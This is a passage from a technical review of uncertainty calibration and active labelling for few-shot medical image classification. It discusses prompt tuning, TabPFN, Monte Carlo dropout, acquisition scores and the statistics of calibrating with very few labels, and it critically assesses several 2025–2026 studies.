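$$p(B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot z + b))},$$

which is the softmax for two classes. With far more features than images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the ten images perfectly, even if someone had assigned their labels by tossing a coin. Once it does, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by any number above one lowers the training loss without changing a single predicted label. If $w \cdot z + b = 1$ for the next patient, the probability of B is 73%. Doubling the weights makes it 88%, and multiplying them by five makes it 99%. The ten images always favour the larger weights, so the confidence depends on when training stops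 or on how strongly a penalty restrains the weights. Engineers normally choose these settings with extra labelled cases, which the clinic doesn't have.

Adapters are small trainable layers added to the frozen network. The adapted network ends in the same softmax and has more parameters to fit. In both versions, the score does not account for other weights that would also separate the ten images. It also leaves out uncertainty about the features, as Bayesian MAML's particles do on photographs.

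### Tuning the prompt of a vision-language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It can therefore classify without any labelled examples, by comparing an image with a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by each class name. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, write the probability of class $i$ as

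$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class $i$, and $\tau$ is a fixed multiplier. With $\tau = 100$, similarities of 0.25 for A and 0.24 for B give A a probability of 73%. A gap of 0.03 instead of 0.01 would give 95%, so a very small shift in the text vectors changes the confidence a great deal.

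Prompt tuning replaces "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors. Gradient descent adjusts these on the support set while the rest of the model stays fixed, producing one prompt and one softmax. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed conditions, so if only A and B are listed, a patient who has neither still gets a confident-looking split between them. Because all classes share the learned vectors, tuning them to separate A from B also moves the text vector of every other condition that the clinic might later add by name.

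### Putting the examples in the input

TabPFN is a model for tables, such as a list of patients with ages and blood values. Researchers at the University of Freiburg introduced it in 2022. They trained it on a very large number of synthetic tables, each generated by a randomly drawn rule. It takes the labelled rows $D$ and an unlabelled row $x$ together and returns a probability $q(y \mid x, D)$ in one pass. Its average training loss splits into two parts:

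$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, D))\big].$$

Here $p(y \mid x, D)$ is the exact Bayesian prediction, averaged over all the rules that could have generated the table. The entropy term doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. TabPFN is thus a form of Bayesian meta-learning that uses synthetic tasks instead of real ones. Its softmax averages over the classifiers that fit the data, unlike the softmax of a linear classifier.

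The average still doesn't show which kind of doubt produced a 50% prediction. In principle, the clinic can find out by adding the query to the table with an imagined label and running the model again. For the dark, smooth lesion from earlier, a colour rule gave B a 95% chance and a border rule gave it 5%. If the table also contained an identical lesion labelled B, an exact Bayesian prediction would rise from 50% to about 90%, because the colour rule would become much more credible. For the blurred lesion, which both rules put at 50%, the prediction would stay at 50%. How close TabPFN comes to this depends on how well the network approximates $p$ and on whether real patient data resemble the synthetic tables.

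A language model can also take the ten labelled cases in its prompt, but nobody trained it to return a Bayesian average over classification rules. Its confidence can come from three places:

- **Token probabilities.** The softmax gives a probability for the next piece of text. The probability of the diagnosis may be spread over several wordings, such as "B" and "probably B".
- **Sampling.** The clinic can run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If the answer is a single letter, the count only reproduces the softmax. Sampling adds information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because different runs may take different routes.
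- **Stated confidence.** The model can write "90% sure", but that number is more generated text.

None of these shows how many rules fit the ten examples. Reordering the examples, or leaving out one at a time, gives a rough check. A diagnosis that changes with their order is unreliable, however confident the model is. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, summarise earlier medical studies as finding that a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities are both poor guides to whether it is right. They attribute this to later stages of training, which make models more accurate and useful but also inflate their confidence.

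### How a few examples can spoil calibration

CLIP's original confidence reflects pretraining on a very large number of captioned images. The tuning loss depends only on the support set, so it does nothing to preserve the confidence that pretraining produced for other images and classes. The support set can also misrepresent how common each condition is. Half of the clinic's ten images show A and half show B. If only one patient in ten has B, a classifier that outputs a 73% chance of B after training on this balanced set should output about 23%.

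Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on eleven datasets of everyday images, including aircraft, flowers and satellite pictures. They split each dataset's classes in two, tuned the prompt on 16 images per class from one half, and tested on both halves. CoOp is the basic method described above. KgCoOp also keeps the learned prompt close to a handwritten one, and MaPLe also tunes the image side.

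| Method | Accuracy, seen classes | ECE, seen | Accuracy, unseen classes | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no tuning | 69.5% | 3.58% | 74.3% | 4.43% |
| CoOp | 81.0% | 6.35% | 68.3% | 12.45% |
| KgCoOp | 81.2% | 6.02% | 73.7% | 3.71% |
| MaPLe | 82.4% | 3.19% | 75.2% | 5.76% |
| CoOp with two added penalties | 82.6% | 2.93% | 69.3% | 4.79% |

(The MaPLe averages for seen classes leave out ImageNet.) CoOp gained more than 11 points of accuracy on the classes it was tuned on. On unseen classes it lost six points, and its calibration error nearly tripled. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on unseen ones, and overconfidence is the more dangerous of the two. On unseen classes, CoOp had a higher ECE than untuned CLIP on ten of the eleven datasets. On seen classes, most of the increase came from the aircraft images, where CoOp's ECE was 25.7%.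 Its average over the other ten datasets was 4.4%, against 3.6% for untuned CLIP. KgCoOp's result on unseen classes shows that tuning need not harm calibration there if the method keeps the prompt near its starting point.

The two added penalties in the last row are the researchers' own remedy. Let $m_i$ be the margin on training image $i$, meaning the score of the right class minus the score of its strongest competitor. One penalty is

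$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\, \text{mean}(m_i) + \beta\, \text{Var}(m_i),$$

which raises the average margin and discourages a few very large ones. The other keeps the mean and covariance of the tuned text vectors close to those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mom}} = \|\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}\|^2 + \|\Sigma_{\text{tuned}} - \Sigma_{\text{CLIP}}\|_F^2.$$

Together they cut CoOp's ECE by more than half on both groups of classes. But on unseen classes CoOp was still less accurate than untuned CLIP and no better calibrated. Temperature scaling did about as well on seen classes, with an ECE of 2.96%. It divides all scores by one number, which cannot change a prediction, yet its reported accuracy of 83.1% differed from plain CoOp's by two points. That difference must come from separate training runs, so small differences between methods in this experiment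 mean little.

### Prompt tuning on medical images

The same study tested PLIP and QuiltNet, two models pretrained on tissue images, on three histopathology datasets. With plain prompt tuning, ECE averaged 11.1% and ranged from 2.5% to 19.7% across models and datasets. The two penalties lowered the average to 7.1%.

A larger test suggests that tuning may do less harm to calibration on medical images. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tuned eight general and medical models with 16 images per class on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They compared plain tuning with several calibration methods and with the untuned models. On test images from the same source as the tuning images, plain tuning had the lowest ECE more often than any existing alternative, while the untuned models varied widely. One likely reason is that untuned CLIP is well calibrated on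 the everyday photographs that resemble its pretraining data but poorly calibrated on retinal scans, so tuning on a few medical examples has less room to make calibration worse.

For retinal photographs, plain tuning gave an ECE between 3.4% and 6.7%, with accuracies of 60% to 69%. For chest X-rays, the choice of model mattered far more. BioMedCLIP, which learned from a broad set of images and text from biomedical papers, had an ECE of 7.8%, but MedCLIP, another medical model, had an ECE of 24.0%. Medical pretraining therefore does not guarantee reliable confidence. On images from other sources, the ECE rose for every combination of model and image type.

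Calibration rankings from everyday photographs did not hold in medicine either. CoOp was among the worst-calibrated methods on seen classes in the first study, but among the best for grading diabetic eye disease, with an ECE of roughly 4%. ProGrad, another tuning method, had an ECE of about 5% on photographs but about 23% on retinal images. The ECE also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 2.49 percentage points for the models listed, so the calibration a clinic gets from tuning a prompt once depends partly on chance.

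A correction for underconfidence can worsen the calibration of a model that is already overconfident. Sharifdeen and colleagues added a penalty that widens the gap between the right class and all others, because the tuned models were underconfident on retinal images. It gave the lowest ECE in ten of the twelve combinations they tested. In the other two, both on tissue slides, the models were already overconfident, and the penalty raised the ECE from 7.0% to 9.9% for PLIP and from 6.2% to 8.6% for QuiltNet. A clinic would have to know whether its model is underconfident or overconfident before choosing a correction, and that is hard to judge reliably from ten labelled images.

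### Confidence in a written diagnosis

OmniMed-Jev tests whether part of the problem comes from making a model write its answer as text. Tang and Chen trained one medical vision-language model in two ways on the same 23,558 cases from fifteen datasets. One version writes out its answer, and the other has an added output head that gives a probability for every option on a supplied list. They tested both on 726 further cases.

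| Task | ECE, written answer | ECE, scored options | Result, written answer | Result, scored options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue or disease class | 26% | 8% | 64.7% balanced accuracy | 68.9% |
| Findings on a chest X-ray | 30% | 1% | F1 0.54 | F1 0.56 |
| Cell counts | 42% | 4% | mean error 2.14 | mean error 2.52 |
| Heart and retina scores | 13% | 9% | mean error 3.34 | mean error 2.95 |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was for cell counts, where the written answers were better. The large differences are all in calibration. But the written answers have no natural probability, so Tang and Chen reconstructed one by adding up the log-probabilities of the words in each option and rescaling the results to sum to one over the list. For cell counts, this reconstruction never ranked the correct count first in 126 cases, even though the counts the model wrote were the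 more accurate ones. The 42% therefore reflects the reconstruction at least as much as the model. The 4% also looks better than it should, because it includes 75 easier counts that the 42% leaves out.

Tang and Chen acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the output format. The version with the scoring head had extra parameters and learned from 155,729 separate decisions, up to fourteen per X-ray, while the other version learned from one answer per case. The test cases came from the same sources as the training cases. The experiment also used too many training cases to count as few-shot learning. It supports reading a confidence from explicit options instead of generated text, but it doesn't show how that confidence would behave after ten examples.

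Two further tests revealed problems that the scored probabilities do not show. Shuffling the order of the options changed about one in ten classification answers, even though the options had also been shuffled during training. The second test added a "none" option, which should receive more probability when the model is likely to be wrong. Instead, it received an average of 40% when the model's answer was correct and 17% when it was wrong, and Tang and Chen could not explain why. A clinic that relied on "none" to detect unfamiliar conditions would therefore have sent the wrong patients to the doctor.

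### Adding noise to a finished model

Sampling can also take place inside the model. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model several times on the same text while randomly switching off some of its units, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. It gives less weight to words whose internal representation varies a lot between runs, and marks a case as uncertain if the entropy of the final prediction is too high. The method needs no retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested it on medical exam questions, questions about research abstracts, and hospital records, with models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, all now old.

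They claim a reduction in overconfidence of 32% to 48%. When GPT-2 learned from one medical dataset and answered questions from another, for example, the ECE fell from 18.2% to 11.3% in one pairing and from 16.5% to 9.7% in another. On the exam questions, however, the lowest ECE came from isotonic regression, a simple correction that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy on labelled validation cases. The figures for GPT-4 are hard to interpret, because the method changes a model's internal representations and OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to GPT-4's.

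Adding dropout to ClinicalBERT, a smaller model trained on hospital notes, raised its "clinical uncertainty score" and lowered its "trustworthiness index". Both changes are for the worse by the paper's own definitions, but Hossain and colleagues interpret them as healthy caution. They also say that taking ten samples adds under 10% to the running time, but in their measurements the time per question nearly doubled, from 32 to 60 milliseconds.

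They estimate from a simulation that the system could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors by flagging uncertain predictions for human review. Flagging an error prevents it only if the reviewer reaches the right diagnosis, so the benefit in a hospital would depend on the reviewers' accuracy.

Another weakness of dropout for few-shot learning is that it adds the same amount of noise to the model whether a clinic has labelled ten cases or ten thousand. The dropout rate determines this amount, and Hossain and colleagues set it at 0.3 after trying several values. PLATIPUS had a similar problem because it added the same amount of noise on every task, but it learned that amount from earlier tasks.

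### Compared with Bayesian meta-learning

The gain in accuracy from large pretrained models is hard to measure exactly because the tests differ. On ImageNet, CoOp reached 75.6% when choosing among hundreds of seen classes with 16 images of each. Ravi and Beatson's method reached 45.0% when choosing among five classes from miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, with one image of each. CoOp had more labelled images, and CLIP's pretraining probably included many similar objects, but CoOp scored much higher on a harder choice, so large pretrained models are almost certainly the more accurate starting point.

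A clinic that uses a tuned prompt or a linear classifier loses a stated prior, which it could have checked, and the posterior that follows from it. TabPFN still uses Bayesian averaging, but its synthetic training tables were not designed to resemble a particular clinic's patients.

The clinic can recover part of the Bayesian account by keeping the large model frozen and treating only the weights of the final classifier as uncertain. If the score $w \cdot z + b$ for a new image has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ under the posterior, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

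$$p(B) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-m / \sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}\big)}.$$

For $m = 3$, the predicted probability is 95% if the classifier's uncertainty is ignored, but 80% if it is included with $s = 3$. The variance tends to be larger for images whose features differ from those of the ten labelled ones, and it shrinks as the clinic adds informative labels. Averaging over this uncertainty takes very little computation. The clinic has to choose a prior for the weights, though meta-training on related tasks could supply one instead. The average also omits uncertainty about the frozen features, so a prediction can be wrong even when its probability is high.

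## Choosing which cases to have labelled

The clinic may have thousands of undiagnosed images from its new scanner, but a dermatologist with time to confirm only twenty. Active labelling tries to use those twenty labels where they will improve the classifier most. It works in a loop:

1. Fit the model to the current support set. If the method allows it, draw several classifiers that all fit, for example by Bayesian meta-learning.
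2. Calculate an acquisition score for every unlabelled image.
3. Ask the expert to label the image with the highest score, or a small batch of high-scoring images.
4. Add the new labels to the support set and go back to step 1, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

Few-shot learners suit this loop because the clinic can refit them after every label with only a few gradient steps or a closed-form update.

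### Four acquisition scores and two scans

For an image $x$, let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that sampled classifier $m$ gives to class $k$, and let $\bar p(k)$ be the average over all $M$ classifiers. Four common scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{predictive entropy} &= H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p(k) \log_2 \bar p(k), \\
\text{variation ratio} &= 1 - \max_k \bar p(k), \\
\text{variance (for one class } k) &= \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p_m(k) - \bar p(k)\big)^2, \\
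\text{mutual information} &= H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).
\end{aligned}$$

Predictive entropy and the variation ratio depend only on the average prediction, so one classifier is enough to compute them. Variance and mutual information need several classifiers. In regression, variance means the variance of the predicted values. Mutual information is the epistemic term from the earlier split of entropy, and researchers call it BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) when they use it as an acquisition score.

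Suppose four sampled classifiers estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour. All four give scan A 0.5, but they give scan B 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Score | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a tumour | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variation ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

The mutual information is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about which classifier is right. The four start out equally credible, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. If the expert finds a tumour on scan B, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the two classifiers that gave 0.95 from 25% to 47.5% each and lowers the others to 2.5% each. That leaves 1.29 bits, a reduction of 0.71. Finding no tumour would reduce the uncertainty by the same amount, but in favour of the other two classifiers. For scan A, every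 classifier gave a probability of 0.5, so neither answer would change the weights.

A clinician may need to decide on both scans now, because the software can do no better than a coin toss on either. But under this model, the software is expected to learn only from B's label. This assumes that the four classifiers are a fair sample of the possible ones. If none of them uses a feature that would determine scan A's diagnosis, A's label could also be useful, even though its score would still be zero.

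Variance and mutual information usually give similar rankings of which scans are worth labelling, but they can differ for rare conditions. Suppose two classifiers give one scan a 1% and a 10% chance of disease, and another scan 45% and 55%. The variance is slightly higher for the second scan, but the mutual information is more than four times as high for the first (0.032 bits against 0.007). On average, a label gives more evidence about which classifier is right when they disagree tenfold about a small risk than when they disagree mildly near 50%. Neither score accounts for how many future patients will have similar scans, so an unusual image can score highly even if its label would help almost nobody.

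### Tests with few-shot learners

Finn and colleagues also tested active labelling with PLATIPUS on their line and sine-curve tasks. They gave each model five labelled points from a small part of the input range, then up to five more. For PLATIPUS, they added these one at a time, each where its sampled functions had the highest variance. MAML produces only one function, so they chose its extra points at random. With one to three extra points, PLATIPUS's error fell much more than MAML's.

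This comparison changes both the model and the selection rule. PLATIPUS might have learned more than MAML from random points too, and running it with random selection would have shown how much the choice of points contributed. The setting also favoured active labelling. The first five points left most of the range unexplored, and the noise was the same everywhere, so no region stayed ambiguous after labelling the way scan A does.

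Gaussian-process learners have a built-in way to avoid redundant requests. In the drug-discovery tasks of Tossou and colleagues, a chemist could use an acquisition score to choose which molecule to measure next. For example, two candidates might barely resemble the one molecule already measured (similarity 0.1) but closely resemble each other (0.95). With a noise level of 0.1, both have a variance of 0.99. Once the chemist measures one, the other's variance falls to 0.18, whatever the result. A laboratory could therefore choose a whole batch of different molecules before any measurements come back. In Tossou and colleagues' own version this is only approximate, because the features depend on the measured values and so change with each result.

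A neural process has no such formula, so whether its spread falls for the near-duplicate depends on what it learned in meta-training. The Gaussian process is therefore easier to trust for batch selection, provided its measure of similarity is right.

Bateni, Barber and colleagues (2022) tested active labelling of images in *Beyond Simple Meta-Learning*, using two models based on Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes (CNAPS). Both models adjust a pretrained network to the support set. Simple CNAPS then compares a query with the average and spread of each class, and Transductive CNAPS also uses the unlabelled images to refine those averages and spreads. Neither model was trained for active labelling. Labels were added one at a time, on small photographs (CIFAR10) and handwritten characters (Omniglot), and choosing images by uncertainty scores beat choosing them at random for both models.

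The gain over random selection was larger for Simple CNAPS than for the transductive version. Bateni and colleagues suggest that the transductive version had already extracted much of the information in the unlabelled images, or that its uncertainty was less well calibrated. They credit good calibration for the gains in general, but a score only has to rank images usefully, which it can do even if its probabilities are wrong. They also cite a less encouraging study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who tried several selection strategies with Simple CNAPS and prototypical networks and concluded that few-shot active learning needs better strategies.

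In *Few Is Enough*, Yuan, Mobiny and colleagues (2020) studied few-shot classification of rat brain cells. They collected 4,000 cells of five types, and each task was to tell one type from the others. They meta-trained on three types and tested on the remaining two. Three tasks are very few for meta-learning, so they created more by swapping the labels, shuffling the image channels and rotating the images. For a new cell type, they requested labels for the cells with the highest predictive entropy under Monte Carlo dropout.

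| Method | Labelled cells | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 16 | 63.7% |
| Ordinary MAML | 16 | 40.9% |
| MAML with extra tasks, random cells | 16 | 79.1% |
| MAML with extra tasks, uncertain cells | 16 | 90.2% |
| MAML with extra tasks, uncertain cells | 160 | 95.0% |
| Network trained from scratch | 960 | 95.0% |

Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of 50 percentage points over MAML, but MAML did worse than guessing here, so that comparison means little. The relevant gain is from 79.1% to 90.2%, and selection may not account for all of it, because the version with active labelling also varied the number of support examples during meta-training. The formula for the acquisition score also refers to cells in the test set. Unless this is a slip in the notation, some of the labelled cells may have counted towards the final accuracy.

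### Starting with almost no labels

An acquisition score based on uncertainty requires a model that has already learned something about the task. Suppose condition B has a dark form and a red form, but all five B images in the support set show the dark one. The classifier learns that dark lesions are B and gives red lesions a 3% chance of B. The entropy of these predictions is low, so the loop doesn't request labels for the red lesions, and the classifier keeps missing the red form. With no labels at all, there is no classifier from which to compute uncertainty. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

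Diverse selection avoids the problem because it doesn't use predictions. A pretrained network turns every unlabelled image into features, and an algorithm picks images spread across the feature space. ALPS sorts the images into as many clusters as there are labels available and picks the image nearest the centre of each. Farthest-point sampling keeps adding images far from those already picked. If the red lesions form their own cluster, both methods are likely to pick one of them.

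In *MedCAL-Bench*, the largest test of this approach in medicine, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined 14 pretrained models with 7 selection strategies on 7 datasets, three for classification and four for segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion). They used the pretrained models only to help choose which images to label, then trained a separate network on those images. The results therefore measure the quality of the selection, not how well the pretrained models classify.

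The table below shows classification accuracy averaged over three label budgets. The ranges cover three families of pretrained model: CLIP, SAM (trained to outline objects) and DINO (trained on images alone). RepDiv picks images that resemble many unlabelled ones but differ from those already picked, and Coreset selects a small subset that represents the whole dataset. The last column shows how many of the 21 combinations of strategy and family beat random selection.

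| Dataset | Random | Farthest-point | RepDiv | Coreset | Better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 71.2% | 70.7–71.6% | 69.9–70.7% | 70.9–71.2% | 4 of 21 |
| Breast ultrasound | 79.5% | 80.8–83.3% | 75.6–84.0% | 80.8–83.3% | 17 of 21 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 89.0% | 89.4–90.9% | 89.1–89.9% | 82.7–88.0% | 9 of 21 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that most strategies beat random selection on most datasets, but also call random selection "still a strong competitor". "Strong competitor" fits the classification results better, since only 30 of the 63 combinations beat random selection. They name RepDiv as the best strategy for classification, but farthest-point sampling has a higher plain average across the accuracies they list, at 81.0% against 80.2% for RepDiv and 79.9% for random selection.

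Diverse selection helped most with the fewest labels. On breast ultrasound with 5% of the images labelled, farthest-point sampling reached between 77.6% and 82.1%, compared with 73.7% for random selection. The advantage disappeared with 15% labelled. The choice of features mattered as much as the strategy. With 5% labelled, RepDiv reached 80.8% using DINO's features but only 62.2% using CLIP's, and a clinic could not know beforehand which would suit its images. Medical pretraining did not guarantee good results either. MedCLIP, which was pretrained on X-rays, did well on chest X-rays but poorly on skin and breast images.

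For segmentation, ALPS with DINO's features beat random selection on all four datasets, though by less than two points on Dice, a measure of how well two outlines overlap. Choosing unusual images can waste labels. A strategy called BAL prioritises images on the border between two clusters, and on heart scans many of these showed mostly background. With SAM's features and 5% of the slices labelled, BAL's Dice score was 27%, against 67% for random selection.

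Zhu and colleagues left out selection by uncertainty because they did not expect a pretrained model to give reliable uncertainty for a task it had not learned. Their benchmark therefore cannot show that selecting diverse cases works better at the start than selecting uncertain ones. Its labelling budgets are also larger than the clinic's. For skin lesions, 1% of the dataset is up to 100 images across seven classes.

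### Moving from diversity to uncertainty

Once the first labels have produced a usable model, uncertainty becomes more informative. But the images with the highest scores may be nearly identical, in which case the second label adds little to the first. Levy, Assayag and colleagues (2026), in *From Cold Start to Active Learning*, therefore start with diverse images and then use a combined score,

$$S(i) = \alpha \tilde D(i) + (1-\alpha)\tilde H(i),$$

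where $\tilde D(i)$ is the distance from image $i$ to the nearest image already selected, $\tilde H(i)$ is its average entropy, and both are rescaled to a common range. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an image with an entropy of 1 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.55. An image with an entropy of 0.7 and a distance of 0.6 scores 0.65 and goes to the expert first.

The method was tested on three small segmentation datasets, with 8 to 39 labelled images and 11 runs per dataset. On one set of chest X-rays, starting with a diverse selection of images gave a Dice score of 0.929, against 0.918 for random selection, and the combined score improved Dice from 0.919 to 0.939 in the active stage. On brain scans, the diverse starting selection hardly changed Dice, and the active stage raised it from 0.816 to 0.826.

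These chest X-rays were probably easier than those seen in a clinic. An automated system had drawn the reference outlines, and Levy and colleagues kept only the 300 of 800 images with the highest estimated quality. They also measure distance on a two-dimensional map of the features, made with t-SNE. The map lets a doctor see which images the method selects and why, but t-SNE preserves small distances better than large ones, and the method needs the large distances to pick the farthest image.

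### Rare conditions

A small random sample of cases will probably miss a rare condition, but uncertainty can help find it once a model has some idea of the classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), using tissue images with very unequal class sizes. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common ones don't dominate. With 10% of the images labelled, random selection reached 46.9%. Selecting the images with the lowest confidence, which for a single network is the same as selecting by variation ratio, reached 56.5%.

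Their own method, PriorAL, adds a large pretrained model that guesses a label for every image. It multiplies that model's probabilities by those of the small network in training, rescales them to sum to one, and calculates the entropy $H(x)$ of the result. It then weights the entropy by how common the guessed class is:

$$H_b(x) = H(x)\,\frac{w_{\bar y(x)}}{w_{\max}}.$$

Here $w_{\bar y(x)}$ is the number of unlabelled images with the same guessed label as $x$, and $w_{\max}$ is that number for the most common guess. Images with a high $H_b$ become candidates for the expert to label. The rest go straight into training with their guessed labels.

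The weighting can make an expert less likely to check a suspected tumour than a clearer healthy image. Suppose the large model labels 900 images "healthy" and 100 "tumour". A suspected tumour with an entropy of 1 bit then scores only 0.11, while a fairly clear healthy image with an entropy of 0.2 bits scores 0.2. The suspected tumour is therefore more likely to enter training with an unchecked label. The weighting does keep rare classes in the training data, and removing it on a set of text questions lowered balanced test accuracy from 81.3% to 73.6% with 10% labelled. A hospital might still want a doctor to check every suspected tumour.

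On the tissue images, PriorAL reached 58.1% with 10% labelled, slightly above selection by lowest confidence. With 20% labelled it reached 57.9%, below the 59.6% of BADGE, an older method that selects images whose labels would change the network strongly and in different ways. The large model could contribute little here, because training on its predictions alone gave only 16% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues claim that their method needs less than half as many labels, but on everyday photographs, one of their main examples, training on the predictions gave 67.5% with no human labels at all. Labelling 10% of the images raised this only to 67.9%, so nearly all of the reduction in labels came from the pretrained model. Labelling 10% to 20% of a dataset also takes far more labels than few-shot learning uses.

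### The chosen cases are a biased test

The clinic may want to use its new labels to check the model's accuracy, but active labelling selects unusual or difficult cases, which are not a random sample of patients. Suppose the model is 80% confident on each of 1,000 images. It is right on 83% of the 900 ordinary images and 53% of the 100 unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. If active labelling selects 80 unusual images and 20 ordinary ones, the model will be right on only about 59% of them. The clinic would then underestimate the model's overall accuracy by 21 points and conclude that the model is overconfident by the same amount. Lowering every confidence score to 59% would make the model much too cautious with ordinary patients.

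If the clinic selects cases by confidence score alone, the measured accuracy at each confidence level is still correct on average. The overall accuracy and ECE are wrong, however, because the sample contains too many low-confidence cases. The bias reverses if the clinic tests the model on labels used to train it, because the model may have memorised them.

The choice of cases to label can also distort the classifier. If most newly labelled images of condition A are borderline cases that resemble condition B, A's prototype in a prototypical network moves towards B, and the network may misclassify typical patients. As with a balanced support set, the predicted probabilities may need correcting for how common each condition is.

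The simplest remedy is to set aside a random sample of patients before the loop begins and use it only for testing. This uses up labels that could have improved the model, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. With 50 random cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The calibration set, which the clinic uses to correct confidence scores, should be separate from this test sample.

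Another remedy is to select images at random but give those with high scores a higher chance. Each label is then weighted by one divided by its image's chance of selection. In the example, an unusual image had an 80% chance and counts 1.25 times, while an ordinary one had a 2.2% chance and counts 45 times. The weighted accuracy averages 80%, the true figure. But it depends heavily on the 20 ordinary images, so its standard error is about 7.6 points, compared with 4 for 100 images chosen purely at random. The clinic must also record each image's chance of selection and the model's prediction before training on the label. The weighting fails if the loop always selects the highest-scoring images, because most images then have no chance of selection and no weight can make up for their absence.

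### When to stop asking for labels

Labelling usually stops when the budget runs out, but a clinic may want to stop earlier or ask for more money. One rule is to stop when the highest acquisition score falls below a threshold. This takes little extra work, but it relies on the same classifiers that chose the images. In the example with red lesions, the scores could all fall close to zero while the classifier still misses every red case. Stopping when predictions no longer change between rounds has the same weakness.

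A better rule weighs the time needed to label more cases against the errors the labels would prevent. If ten more labels would lower the error rate by 0.1 percentage points and the clinic expects 1,000 more patients, the labels would prevent about one error. Whether that is worth a dermatologist's time depends on how much harm the error would do. The clinic can estimate the improvement by comparing error rates on its random test sample across recent rounds of labelling, but 50 cases are too few to measure a change as small as 0.1 percentage points.

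Stopping labelling as soon as the model reaches a target accuracy is risky, because each extra check is another chance for the model to pass by luck. Suppose the target is 90% and the model's true accuracy stays at 85%. On 50 random cases, it has a 22% chance of getting at least 45 right and passing. With five checks, each on a new sample of 50, the chance of passing at least once rises to 71%. A clinic that stops on the first pass should therefore confirm the result on another random sample not used in the decision to stop.

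## Calibrating with very few labels

Suppose the clinic sets aside 20 randomly chosen patients to check its classifier's confidence. The classifier gives each of them a diagnosis with 90% confidence, and 16 of the diagnoses turn out to be right. An accuracy of 80% suggests overconfidence, but a classifier that really is right 90% of the time would still get 16 or fewer right in 13% of such tests. The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are compatible with a result. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ cases it is

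$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 16 out of 20 it runs from 58% to 92%. The stated 90% could therefore be correct, but the true accuracy could also be 60%.

If the measured accuracy stayed at 80%, the clinic would need 35 cases to rule out a true accuracy of 90%. At 85%, it would need about 140. These cases would check only one confidence level, so predictions made with 60% or 75% confidence would each need their own sample.

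### ECE is too high on small samples

With few cases, the expected calibration error (ECE) is also above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated model. The formula takes the absolute gap in each bin, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose such a model is tested on 20 cases, four each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence. The four cases at 75% can only produce an accuracy of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the gap in that bin averages 16 percentage points. Over all five bins, the measured ECE averages 16%, although the true value is 0. With 100 cases in each bin, it would still average about 3%.

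Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real calibration errors. For example, a model might make half its predictions at 95% confidence and half at 65%, and be right 80% of the time in each half. A single bin would show no gap between average confidence and accuracy, but separate bins for the two halves would each show a gap of 15 points.

The clinic can estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have on its 20 cases. It draws random labels from the model's stated probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. If the ECE on the real labels falls within the simulated range, the clinic has no evidence of miscalibration, but the range is so wide that it has little evidence of good calibration either.

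### Training and calibration compete for labels

Calibration needs labelled images that the classifier has not trained on, and every image the clinic holds back is one fewer to learn from. The cost is highest when labels are scarcest. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, report the average accuracy on nine medical tasks of SimpleShot, a method that compares a query with the average features of each class:

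| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.1% | 57.2% | 61.3% | 65.1% | 67.4% |

With two labelled images per class, holding back half of them costs 7.1 points of accuracy. With sixteen, it costs 2.3.

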